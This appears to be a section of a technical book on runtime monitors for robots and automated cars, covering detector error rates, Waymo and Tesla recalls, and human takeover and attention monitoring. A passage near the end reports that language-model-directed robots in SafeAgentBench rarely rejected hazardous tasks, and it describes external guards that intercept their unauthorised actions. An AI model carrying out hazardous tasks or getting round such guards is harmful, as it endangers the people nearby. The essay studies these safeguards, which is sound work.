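Researchers can also compare detectors' false alarm rates at the same detection rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets each detector's threshold to catch 95% of anomalies. A perfect detector would then raise no false alarms, while one that does no better than chance would flag about 95% of normal cases. Many studies report only an average over all possible thresholds, which can make a detector look better than it is in use, when it runs at a single threshold.

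*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for surgical robots on four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Two tasks were in simulation and two on a real robot. The test set had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, filmed by a wrist camera and a fixed camera. The paper's own monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the picture should change after each command, and scores how badly the actual change fits. The table gives the share of failures each monitor missed when 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm.

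| Monitor | Missed, wrist camera | Missed, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor | 3.1% | 51.2% |
| New monitor without the robot's commands | 15.3% | 48.1% |
| Standard out-of-distribution score (logpZO) | 26.9% | 47.2% |
| Another novelty score (random network distillation) | 42.2% | 51.2% |

The position of the camera mattered more than the choice of monitor. From the fixed camera, every method in the table missed about half the failures, presumably because they occurred at the tip of the instrument. A monitor that looked for disagreement among three copies of the robot's controller did worse, missing 65.6%.

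The researchers chose the thresholds in the table after seeing the test runs, which no operator can do. They also tested a threshold set in advance, equal to the highest score in 19 successful runs. Another successful run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest peak score of the 20, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With this threshold, the new monitor missed 4.4% of failures from the wrist camera, and an average of 6.6% across four separately trained versions.

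Successful runs show how high a monitor's score goes when all is well, which helps limit false alarms. They can't limit misses in the same way because they contain no information about how far an unknown failure will raise the score. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found the same imbalance in driving software. When the detector had no information about the new conditions, its false-alarm rate stayed stable, but its average detection delay grew from 8.2 to 12.4 time steps.

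A detector that judges frames one at a time cannot tell that a camera has frozen, because each repeated frame looks normal. When Huang and colleagues made the cameras repeat old frames, their own monitor caught at least nine of ten cases from either view, but no rival method caught more than three. A few lines of code that check whether the picture is changing would probably do better than most of the networks tested.

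Unfamiliar input is also an imperfect sign that a network will make an error. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put three monitors around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked that the aircraft was within the permitted approach path, another looked for unusual image properties, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors caught about half of those errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the network handled correctly.

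The monitors did little better than random rejection. They rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41%. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%. However, the researchers chose simple monitors for illustration and counted a slightly misplaced runway as an error. Some rejected images also came from outside the permitted approach path, where rejection is correct.

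A monitor can instead learn to predict a detector's errors. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained one to recognise photographs in which an object detector would miss a person. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. When standard out-of-distribution methods rejected suspect photographs at a 5% false-alarm rate, it found about 65% of the people in the remaining photographs. With the new monitor, it found 84.5%. The improvement was much smaller on photographs of rain, snow and fog, where the detector found 71.4% with the new monitor and about 68% with the standard methods. These were general photographs, not driving scenes.

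A monitor that does well on a benchmark may also do worse on a real machine. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that reads a robot controller's internal values caught 99% of failures on a simulated benchmark, with 3% false alarms. On a physical robot working at a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. With only 11 failures, the true catch rate could be from about 40% to 94%.

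### Thirty thousand trials without a miss

Small samples are a problem for every kind of monitor. If a monitor's true miss rate is p, the probability that it catches the hazard in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if a monitor catches the hazard in all n trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate is probably below |
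|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The Camry avoided the dummy in all 20 of its runs, day and night, the best result in AAA's test. At 95% confidence, 20 runs without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 14%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a miss, or 2,500 hours at five minutes a run. A single miss would raise the number of runs needed to about 47,000. A software update that changes how the car detects people weakens the earlier evidence, so the count should arguably start again.

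Trials must also resemble the hazards the machine will meet. Thirty thousand runs with a dummy dressed in black would give the Mazda's maker no information about reflective strips.

The miss rates of two separately tested monitors can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. Three hundred trials without a miss would put each monitor's miss rate below 1%, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. But a common cause can make both monitors miss the same hazard, in perception as well as in relays. With thresholds set in advance, the wrist-camera monitor in the surgical study missed 14 failures. The fixed-camera monitor caught 46% of all failures, so it would have caught six or seven of those 14 if its misses had been independent, but it caught only two.

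### What injected faults and simulation add

Real hazards are too rare to wait for, so engineers test monitors with fault injection. They cut a signal, freeze a camera or force a gripper open, then check whether the monitor responds. This is the best way to find a dead channel or a missing check. It measures the miss rate less reliably, because engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and those tend to be obvious.

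In the surgical study, 230 failures were induced and 90 arose naturally. Using the wrist camera, the new monitor missed 3 of the induced failures (1.3%) and 11 of the natural ones (12.2%). Nine of those 11 were slight misalignments, which look much more like a normal run than a gripper suddenly opening does. A developer who had tested only with induced faults would have underestimated the natural miss rate by a factor of nine.

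Test results also depend on which fault the engineer picks. When Dario and colleagues added medium or heavy random noise to their runway images, the monitor that checked image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught about 16% of the errors.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann used a flight simulator to test a network that steers a drone aircraft along a runway's centre line. Each run took about three minutes, so 30,000 runs would take 62 days on one computer, or less than a day on a hundred. Their software saves time by choosing each new run where the result is likely to be most informative, often near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This finds weak spots efficiently,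 but the runs are not a random sample, so the 3/n rule does not apply to them.

The analysis also showed that one set of training data contained only ordinary runs down the runway, with none in which the aircraft entered halfway along. Simulation is good at finding gaps like this, where the missing case differs in a position or speed that the simulator can vary.

Simulation is weaker at reproducing how sensors respond to the world. A simulated pedestrian in reflective strips would have exposed the Mazda's problem only if the simulator reproduced how the strips affect the image from that car's camera at night, under its own headlights. Confirming that it does requires track tests with a real car, and those tests cover only the clothing and lighting they include.

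## Hazards that the rules do not describe

Better sensors and more testing reduce misses, but they do not help when no rule covers the danger. Suppose a crew is working on a walkway above a warehouse aisle and has put a "closed" sign at the aisle's entrance. The warehouse robot has 12 m of clear floor ahead and needs 0.95 m to stop at 1.2 m/s, so its margin h is about 11 m. No rule stops it from driving under people who might drop a wrench.

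This would count as a miss in the table of four outcomes, but it has a different cause from a sensing failure and needs a different fix. A perfect sensor would have stopped the Mazda for the dummy in reflective strips, but in the closed aisle it would correctly measure 12 m of clear floor, so the robot would not stop. Engineers call this an incomplete specification. It breaks the fourth premise of runtime assurance, that the specification names the hazard. A proof that the robot never leaves its safety envelope would still be valid, but the envelope wrongly includes the aisle.

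### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran into this problem repeatedly in 2026. On 11 April one of its driverless cars drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and into a planned freeway work zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars.

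This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The report says the software failed to recognise the work zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Only the first is a missed detection, since a car can detect every cone and still drive between them to avoid something else. Waymo did not say how many of the 13 entries each cause explains.

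Twelve of the 13 happened on two days. The cars share their software, which exposes the fleet to common-cause failures. If one car gets a closure wrong, the next to arrive will probably get it wrong too.

The new software in the June remedy recognises freeway work zones better, ranks them higher relative to other hazards, slows the car when it may be in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned work zones in advance and to let remote staff do more for a car that has entered one.

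Slowing down on suspicion is a good rule because it works even when the software is unsure, although a slow car on an open freeway can be hit from behind. The new ranking is harder to get right. If a truck drops its load in the only open lane, a good driver may swerve between the cones into the closed lane, and a rule that always gave the closure priority would forbid that.

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June they all had the new software. In early November, three of them entered an active work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

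The next day, on Interstate 280, also in the Bay Area, a Waymo car came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The car tried to overtake the patrol cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. It may have kept a safe distance from every patrol car, but a rule that only sets a minimum gap cannot require the car to stay behind them.

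On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The department called the cars' repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued despite earlier fixes. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before it can return. That last category is open-ended, so the regulator has the same difficulty as the engineers in listing everything that matters.

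On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 cars with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closures | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then improved how cars learn of closures and respond |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, then issued the June software and procedures |
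| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | Took its cars off freeways; a lasting remedy is still in development |

There were 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, so the June remedy clearly did not solve the problem. The rate per freeway mile may still have fallen, since the fleet grew in between, but Waymo has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence they rule out only a collision rate above about one in four entries.

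### Stopping, then moving off too soon

The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had completed the software update by 6 November, before it filed the recall. A rule to stop while an officer's hand is up also has to cover moments when the car can't see the hand. The update was for intersections, so it may not help with a rolling roadblock on a freeway.

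Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses a year earlier. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars were slowing or stopping and then driving on before the bus had finished its stop.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a separate feature kept the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then moved to clear the path. The feature had existed for some time without causing this, until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions.

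Stopping for school buses, keeping out of their way and predicting their movements are all sensible aims, and reviewing each one separately would probably have revealed nothing wrong. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the conflict in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all the affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. It formally recalled 3,067 cars on 10 December.

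NHTSA's investigation file includes a letter from the Austin school district in Texas, which had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, while Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

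Some of the five cars may still have been waiting for the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA later identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

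Waymo says it has received no citations since March for passing school buses, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is mildly encouraging, but a citation requires a witness or a camera, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

The rule conflict was probably only part of the problem. Waymo linked just 12 citations to it, and its engineers found it while investigating an increase in illegal passes, which suggests that some passes were already happening for other reasons.

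### Can engineers patch their way to safety?

There is a reasonable case for adding or correcting a rule after each incident. Every incident exposes a kind of hazard that the rules did not cover. Engineers write a rule for it, and the whole fleet gets the rule within days or weeks, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake teaches nobody else. (In June 2026 the update took 13 days to reach all of Waymo's affected cars.) If the new rule works and does no harm elsewhere, that kind of incident stops and the total incident rate falls. The most common hazards are fixed first because they show up soonest.

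How fast the incident rate falls depends on how many kinds of hazard there are. Suppose each kind occurs on average once every m miles, and engineers fix it perfectly the first time it appears. After M miles, the share of kinds that have not yet appeared is e^(−M/m). The table compares two imaginary worlds in which the cars start with the same incident rate.

| | 1,000 kinds of hazard | 100,000 kinds of hazard |
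|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Incident rate at the start | 1 in 100,000 miles | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| Rules added after 300 million miles | 950 | About 3,000 |
| Incident rate after 300 million miles | 1 in 2 million miles | 1 in 103,000 miles |

Patching removes 95% of incidents if there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, but only 3% if there are 100,000, even though engineers write three times as many rules. An engineer who knew only the starting incident rate could not tell which case applied to the cars, but a log in which almost every incident was new would suggest the larger number.

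Work zones, floods, school buses and police officers are common on real roads, so rules for them are worth having, and most of Waymo's incidents have involved ordinary hazards like these. Other hazards are rarer, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many cars met dark traffic lights at the same time. Patching the rules deals with the common hazards, but the set of rare ones that the rules don't cover shrinks slowly, if at all.

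The argument also depends on each new rule leaving the others working, and the school-bus case is a counterexample. Twenty rules form 190 pairs that might conflict, and 100 rules form 4,950. Most pairs never apply at the same moment, but a change elsewhere can bring two rules into conflict, as the new prediction method did. Engineers can reduce the danger by rerunning every old incident in simulation after each change, but this protects only against known conflicts.

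Recurrence is the objection with the most evidence. A person can treat "Do not enter a closed road" as one rule because they will recognise a closure from a sign, a row of cones or a patrol car parked sideways. For software, each of these may be a separate problem. The cars in Phoenix drove past signs at closed ramps, while the cars near San Francisco drove between cones, so a fix for one may not cover the other. A hazard that an incident log lists as one kind may be dozens of kinds for the software, which would move the fleet towards the right-hand column of the table.

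An alternative is to shrink the operational design domain. Waymo did this in the spring of 2026, when it found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a fault in how the car responds after it has detected the water, so the monitor had worked. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Keeping cars off freeways is the same kind of measure. Engineers need to describe only a place or condition in which the hazard occurs, not the hazard itself. Shrinking the domain reduces service, and operators are always under pressure to widen it again. Following the June recall, Waymo started returning to freeways nine days after it began installing the new software.

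### Waymo's crash record

These incidents have to be weighed against the low rate at which Waymo's cars injure people. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers also cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

The method is to divide injury crashes by miles driven and compare the result with an estimated rate for people driving in similar places. Waymo's published comparisons base the human rate on police crash records from the cities where it operates, adjusted upwards because people do not report every crash to the police. A careful comparison has to match the location and correct for unreported crashes, because city streets differ from rural roads and Waymo has to report minor crashes that two human drivers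 might settle between themselves.

Waymo carried out the analysis itself, and the size of the benefit depends partly on the estimate of unreported crashes. The human average includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so Waymo's advantage over sober, alert ones would be smaller. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of the miles come from city streets and the data provide little evidence about freeways. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers average very roughly one death per 80 to 90 million miles, so they would have had only about three in 270 million miles. These limitations are unlikely to turn an 82% reduction into an increase, and the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets is strong.

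But the figure barely reflects rare situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 ran through a closed lane, and on that mile the car was 100 times as likely to injure someone as an average driver on an average mile. The overall reduction would drop only from 82% to 81%, even though road workers in the closed lane would be in serious danger. Driving into a closure or past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect the figure. It is therefore consistent to let Waymo's cars carry passengers on city streets while keeping them off freeways until the company improves how they handle closures.

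### Robots that take instructions in words

A self-driving car has one task, and traffic law covers much of how to do it. A robot directed by a language model may do hundreds of different jobs. The model turns an instruction in ordinary words and a camera image into a plan or a sequence of movements. A warehouse robot told to fetch the pallet from bay 4 may drive at a safe speed, keep its distance from people and lift well within its load limit. But if the pallet contains medicines that an inspector has put on hold, the robot should not have moved it, even though it stayed well within its physical limits.

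Or's review of runtime checks accepts control barrier functions as a strong test of whether a movement is physically safe, but notes that they cannot show whether the site's rules permit the action or whether it suits the task. The review therefore proposes seven checks, and a robot may act only if the action passes them all. They cover the meaning of the request, the reliability of the robot's picture of its surroundings, physical feasibility, timing, site rules, the fallback and the record kept for later review. For the pallet, the check on site rules would need a list of goods on hold. The specification can still be incomplete, because someone has to keep that list up to date.

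In SafeAgentBench, a benchmark cited by Qin, Luan and colleagues, even the most cautious system tested rejected only 10% of hazardous household-style tasks. Newer models may do better, but the result explains the interest in separate guards that do not depend on the language model's judgement.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard and tests it in simulation. The model proposes an action, and the guard checks first whether the robot may use that ability and then whether the action complies with a written set of policies. The policies depend on the setting, so an action allowed in simulation may need a person's approval in a room shared with people. While the robot acts, a monitor checks for problems and can interrupt it, and a recovery step then tries to return the robot to an acceptable condition. Recovery cannot undo some physical damage, such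 as a broken glass.

In 1,000 randomised trials, the guard intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and simpler guards that check an action only before it starts did equally well. But when conditions changed after the robot had begun, the simpler guards detected none of the violations, while the new one detected 61.3%. Continuous monitoring reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. This is a strong argument for checking throughout an action, because a plan that was safe when the robot reached for a pan may not be safe once a child has walked up to the stove.

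The 96.2% figure warrants more caution because the test counts an action as unauthorised only if it breaks a policy. It therefore measures how well the guard enforces rules that someone has already written. A high interception rate would not protect the pallet of medicines if nobody had written a policy about goods on hold.

As with any monitor, the interception rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, here the share of safe actions that the guard blocks. Qin and colleagues found that detecting more violations made the robot less able to continue its work. Adding checks raises the false-alarm rate. If each of Or's seven checks wrongly blocked 1% of safe actions, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 7%. At 200 safe actions an hour, about 14 would be blocked, and each would either leave a job undone or send a question to a person.

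## One person watching one machine

When no rule covers a hazard, the last protection is often a person. One argument for putting imperfect machines on the road is therefore that a person will catch their mistakes. The argument assumes that when the machine makes a mistake, the person will be watching, recognise the danger, and act in time.

The person catches a dangerous mistake only when all three premises hold, so their chances multiply. If each premise holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, the person catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the machine's dangerous mistakes.

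### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked for research into why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and respond whenever it made a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

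Mackworth's double jumps came every few minutes. If a car makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 miles and its owner drives 1,000 miles a month, the mistakes come about ten months apart. But a stopped truck is much easier to see than a double jump.

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with faults and occasionally missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability.

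That last result fits poorly with Mackworth's, since his watchers got worse even with no other task. His signals were fainter and his sessions longer, which may explain the difference. For cars, the 1993 experiment is probably the better guide, because a driver with a phone or a touchscreen always has a second task available.

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, traced the problem to designers automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over when one occurs, which requires skills they no longer practise. *Humans and Automation* similarly criticises designers who automate without regard for human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product.

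### Why a better machine can have a worse supervisor

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less because it has rarely needed checking. It can cancel much of the benefit of improving the machine.

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's dangerous mistakes | 1 in 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 miles |
| Share the supervisor misses | 1% | 20% | 50% |
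| Accidents | 1 in 10,000 miles | 1 in 5,000 miles | 1 in 20,000 miles |

The second version makes a tenth as many mistakes as the first but has twice as many accidents. The third makes a hundredth as many mistakes as the first but still has half as many accidents. Nobody has measured how often supervisors miss mistakes in a real car, so it is unclear whether any model has gone through a stage like the second version's, where accidents rise as mistakes fall. But a low rate of mistakes in a supervised car is not enough to show that the car and driver together are safe.

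Even an attentive supervisor has to recognise both the hazard and that the machine will not deal with it, and the second can be harder. Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches with hands off the wheel. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), above 65 mph the cruise control in the cars investigated would not slow for a stationary vehicle. Ford chose this limit to avoid false braking for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention it.

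A driver who has seen the car slow for traffic hundreds of times has good reason to expect it to slow again. At 75 mph (33.5 m/s), a car that brakes at 4 m/s² has to start braking 140 m before an obstacle to stop in time. Until then, the driver can't tell from the car's behavior whether it will brake. If the driver waits one second longer to find out, only about 107 m are left.

Other mistakes come with even less warning. By October 2025 NHTSA had 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving, a system that requires the driver to pay attention. Many of the drivers said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do, according to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* (2025).

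### Takeover times in metres

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They gave 520 average times, one for each group of drivers and experimental condition. The table converts some of these times into the distance a car covers at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

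| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest condition | 0.69 s | 21 m |
| Very urgent situations | 2.25 s | 68 m |
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| Drivers holding a device | 3.61 s | 108 m |
| Situations with little urgency | 3.95 s | 119 m |
| Slowest condition | 19.79 s | 594 m |

Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes another 90 m, so the average driver needs 172 m in all and a driver holding a device needs 198 m. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry, so their result is less alarming than it looks.

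Comparisons within the same experiment are better evidence of what causes a delay. Holding a device added 1.33 s on average, or 40 m at this speed. Drivers were 1.00 s faster the second time they took over than the first. They responded 1.41 s sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although few studies tested this. Closed eyes added 1.19 s, again in only a few studies.

The standard deviation of 1.45 s describes the spread of the 520 averages, not the spread between drivers. Crashes involve the slowest drivers, as Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out about their own analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, so the spread between drivers matters. Suppose drivers in one condition average 2.72 s with a standard deviation of 1 s, and their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 20 then takes more than 4.6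 s (138 m of travel) and one in 100 more than 5.8 s (175 m), before any braking.

Real takeover times could be longer. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants knew they were in an experiment. The studies also measured the time to a driver's first action, whether or not it was the right one. Later reviews support this caution, as they found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that had no distracting task.

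Drivers can also fail to intervene when they have enough time. In 2022 NHTSA examined crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system, hit emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes with video, the driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicle an average of eight seconds before impact. At 30 m/s a car travels 240 m in that time, which is enough for even the average driver with a device in hand to take over and stop. The drivers probably either weren't watching or expected the car to respond.

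### Monitoring the driver's attention

A car can monitor its driver's attention with a system that works like a dead man's handle. Older systems measure force on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand there while thinking about something else. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls this method inadequate. Newer systems use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head.

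Two fatal crashes in 2024, both involving a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode at night, show how a camera can fail too. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s) when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a freeway, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda, so an attentive person could have seen it in time.

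The Ford's camera recorded where its driver looked in the last five seconds:

- touchscreen, 1.4 s
- road, 0.4 s
- touchscreen, 1.6 s
- road, 0.4 s
- touchscreen, 1.0 s
- road, 0.2 s

The monitor issued an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who had spent four of the last five seconds looking at a screen therefore counted as attentive.

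In Philadelphia on 3 March, another driver hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing their drivers. She had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The camera recorded her as looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds. When NTSB investigators put another person in the same position with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the monitor classed looking at the phone as looking at the road. The monitor was also not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment.

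Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, requires more of a car that is to earn its top rating.

| | Ford's monitor in the two crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected once they total 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 to 0.4 s was enough | 2 s |
| Phone held high on the wheel | Classed as looking at the road | Must be detected |

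The stricter rule might have helped in San Antonio. The driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including four of the last five, so he had already looked away for at least 10 seconds when the car was five seconds, or 167 m, from the Honda. The car would have travelled 91 m during an average takeover, leaving 76 m to stop. Stopping in that distance takes braking of about 7 m/s², which is hard but possible. A lane change would have needed less room.

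But the driver had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he was looking at the screen again three seconds after the later one. An alert can bring someone's eyes back to the road without keeping them there. A more forceful response would be to slow the car or lock the driver out of the system after repeated alerts.

### Tesla's recall and what followed

Tesla tried a lockout in its December 2023 recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role, and Tesla conceded in its recall filing that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. According to Tesla, as quoted by Teslarati, the software update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay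 attention.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but the agency had doubted since April 2024 that the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. It is impossible to tell from the 20 crashes whether the crash rate fell without knowing how many miles the cars were driven.

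NHTSA tested Autopilot with the cabin camera obscured and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the recall update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

Tesla has also been under pressure to reduce alerts. Some owners complained of frequent warnings while they were fully attentive, and critics say an update in May 2025 scaled back the eye tracking in Full Self-Driving, as InsideEVs reports. Less eye tracking would reduce false alarms, but the system would also fail to detect more inattentive drivers.

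In September 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep or otherwise disengaged in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from that year, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes owners defeating the driver-monitoring camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. California had also issued 13 citations. The videos can't show how common sleeping is, because people choose what to post and some clips may be staged, but they are good evidence that the safeguards can be beaten. One owner who admitted to sleeping told NBC that the taboo had faded as the system improved, which is close to the complacency assumed in the table of invented figures.

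Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, asked the US transportation secretary about the videos. He also objected to Tesla's cars encouraging drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". The prompt might prevent some crashes if the driver would otherwise keep steering by hand while drowsy. But it gives the driver a monitoring job, which is even harder while drowsy, and it may persuade some drivers to continue when they would otherwise have stopped to rest.

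The Dutch vehicle regulator approved the supervised system in April 2026 on condition that drivers first complete a tutorial and pass a quiz. Five other EU countries have accepted its certificate. Training can help drivers recognise the system's limits, but it does not keep them awake. The Dutch assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how well the camera performed.

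People also disagree about who is at fault when a supervisor stops supervising. Carmakers point out that their manuals make the driver responsible. NHTSA's investigators wrote in 2022 that misuse by a driver does not necessarily rule out a defect in the car. The investigators' position is more convincing when the misuse is predictable, because a design that works only with unusually attentive drivers will fail with ordinary ones.

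### Second operators, shorter shifts and planted events

Companies that employ supervisors, unlike carmakers, can put two people in the car. If each person misses 20% of hazards independently, both miss 4% of them. But two people in the same quiet car get bored together, and each may rely on the other. If half of each person's misses have a shared cause, the formula for common-cause failures gives 11%. A second operator is still worth having, especially if the two have different duties and one has to check that the other is watching the road.

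Performance in the experiments dropped within 20 to 30 minutes, so shifts should be shorter. Two people could swap every half hour, though private drivers have nobody to swap with. Each swap is also risky because the new supervisor needs time to understand the traffic, so it should happen while the car is parked.

Planted events let operators encounter rare problems more often. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. A car company cannot put real hazards on a public road, but it can test its operators in a simulator or on a closed track. It can also flash a signal that the operator must acknowledge, although noticing a light is much easier than noticing that the car has misjudged a cyclist. As with injected faults, operators who catch planted events may still miss natural ones.

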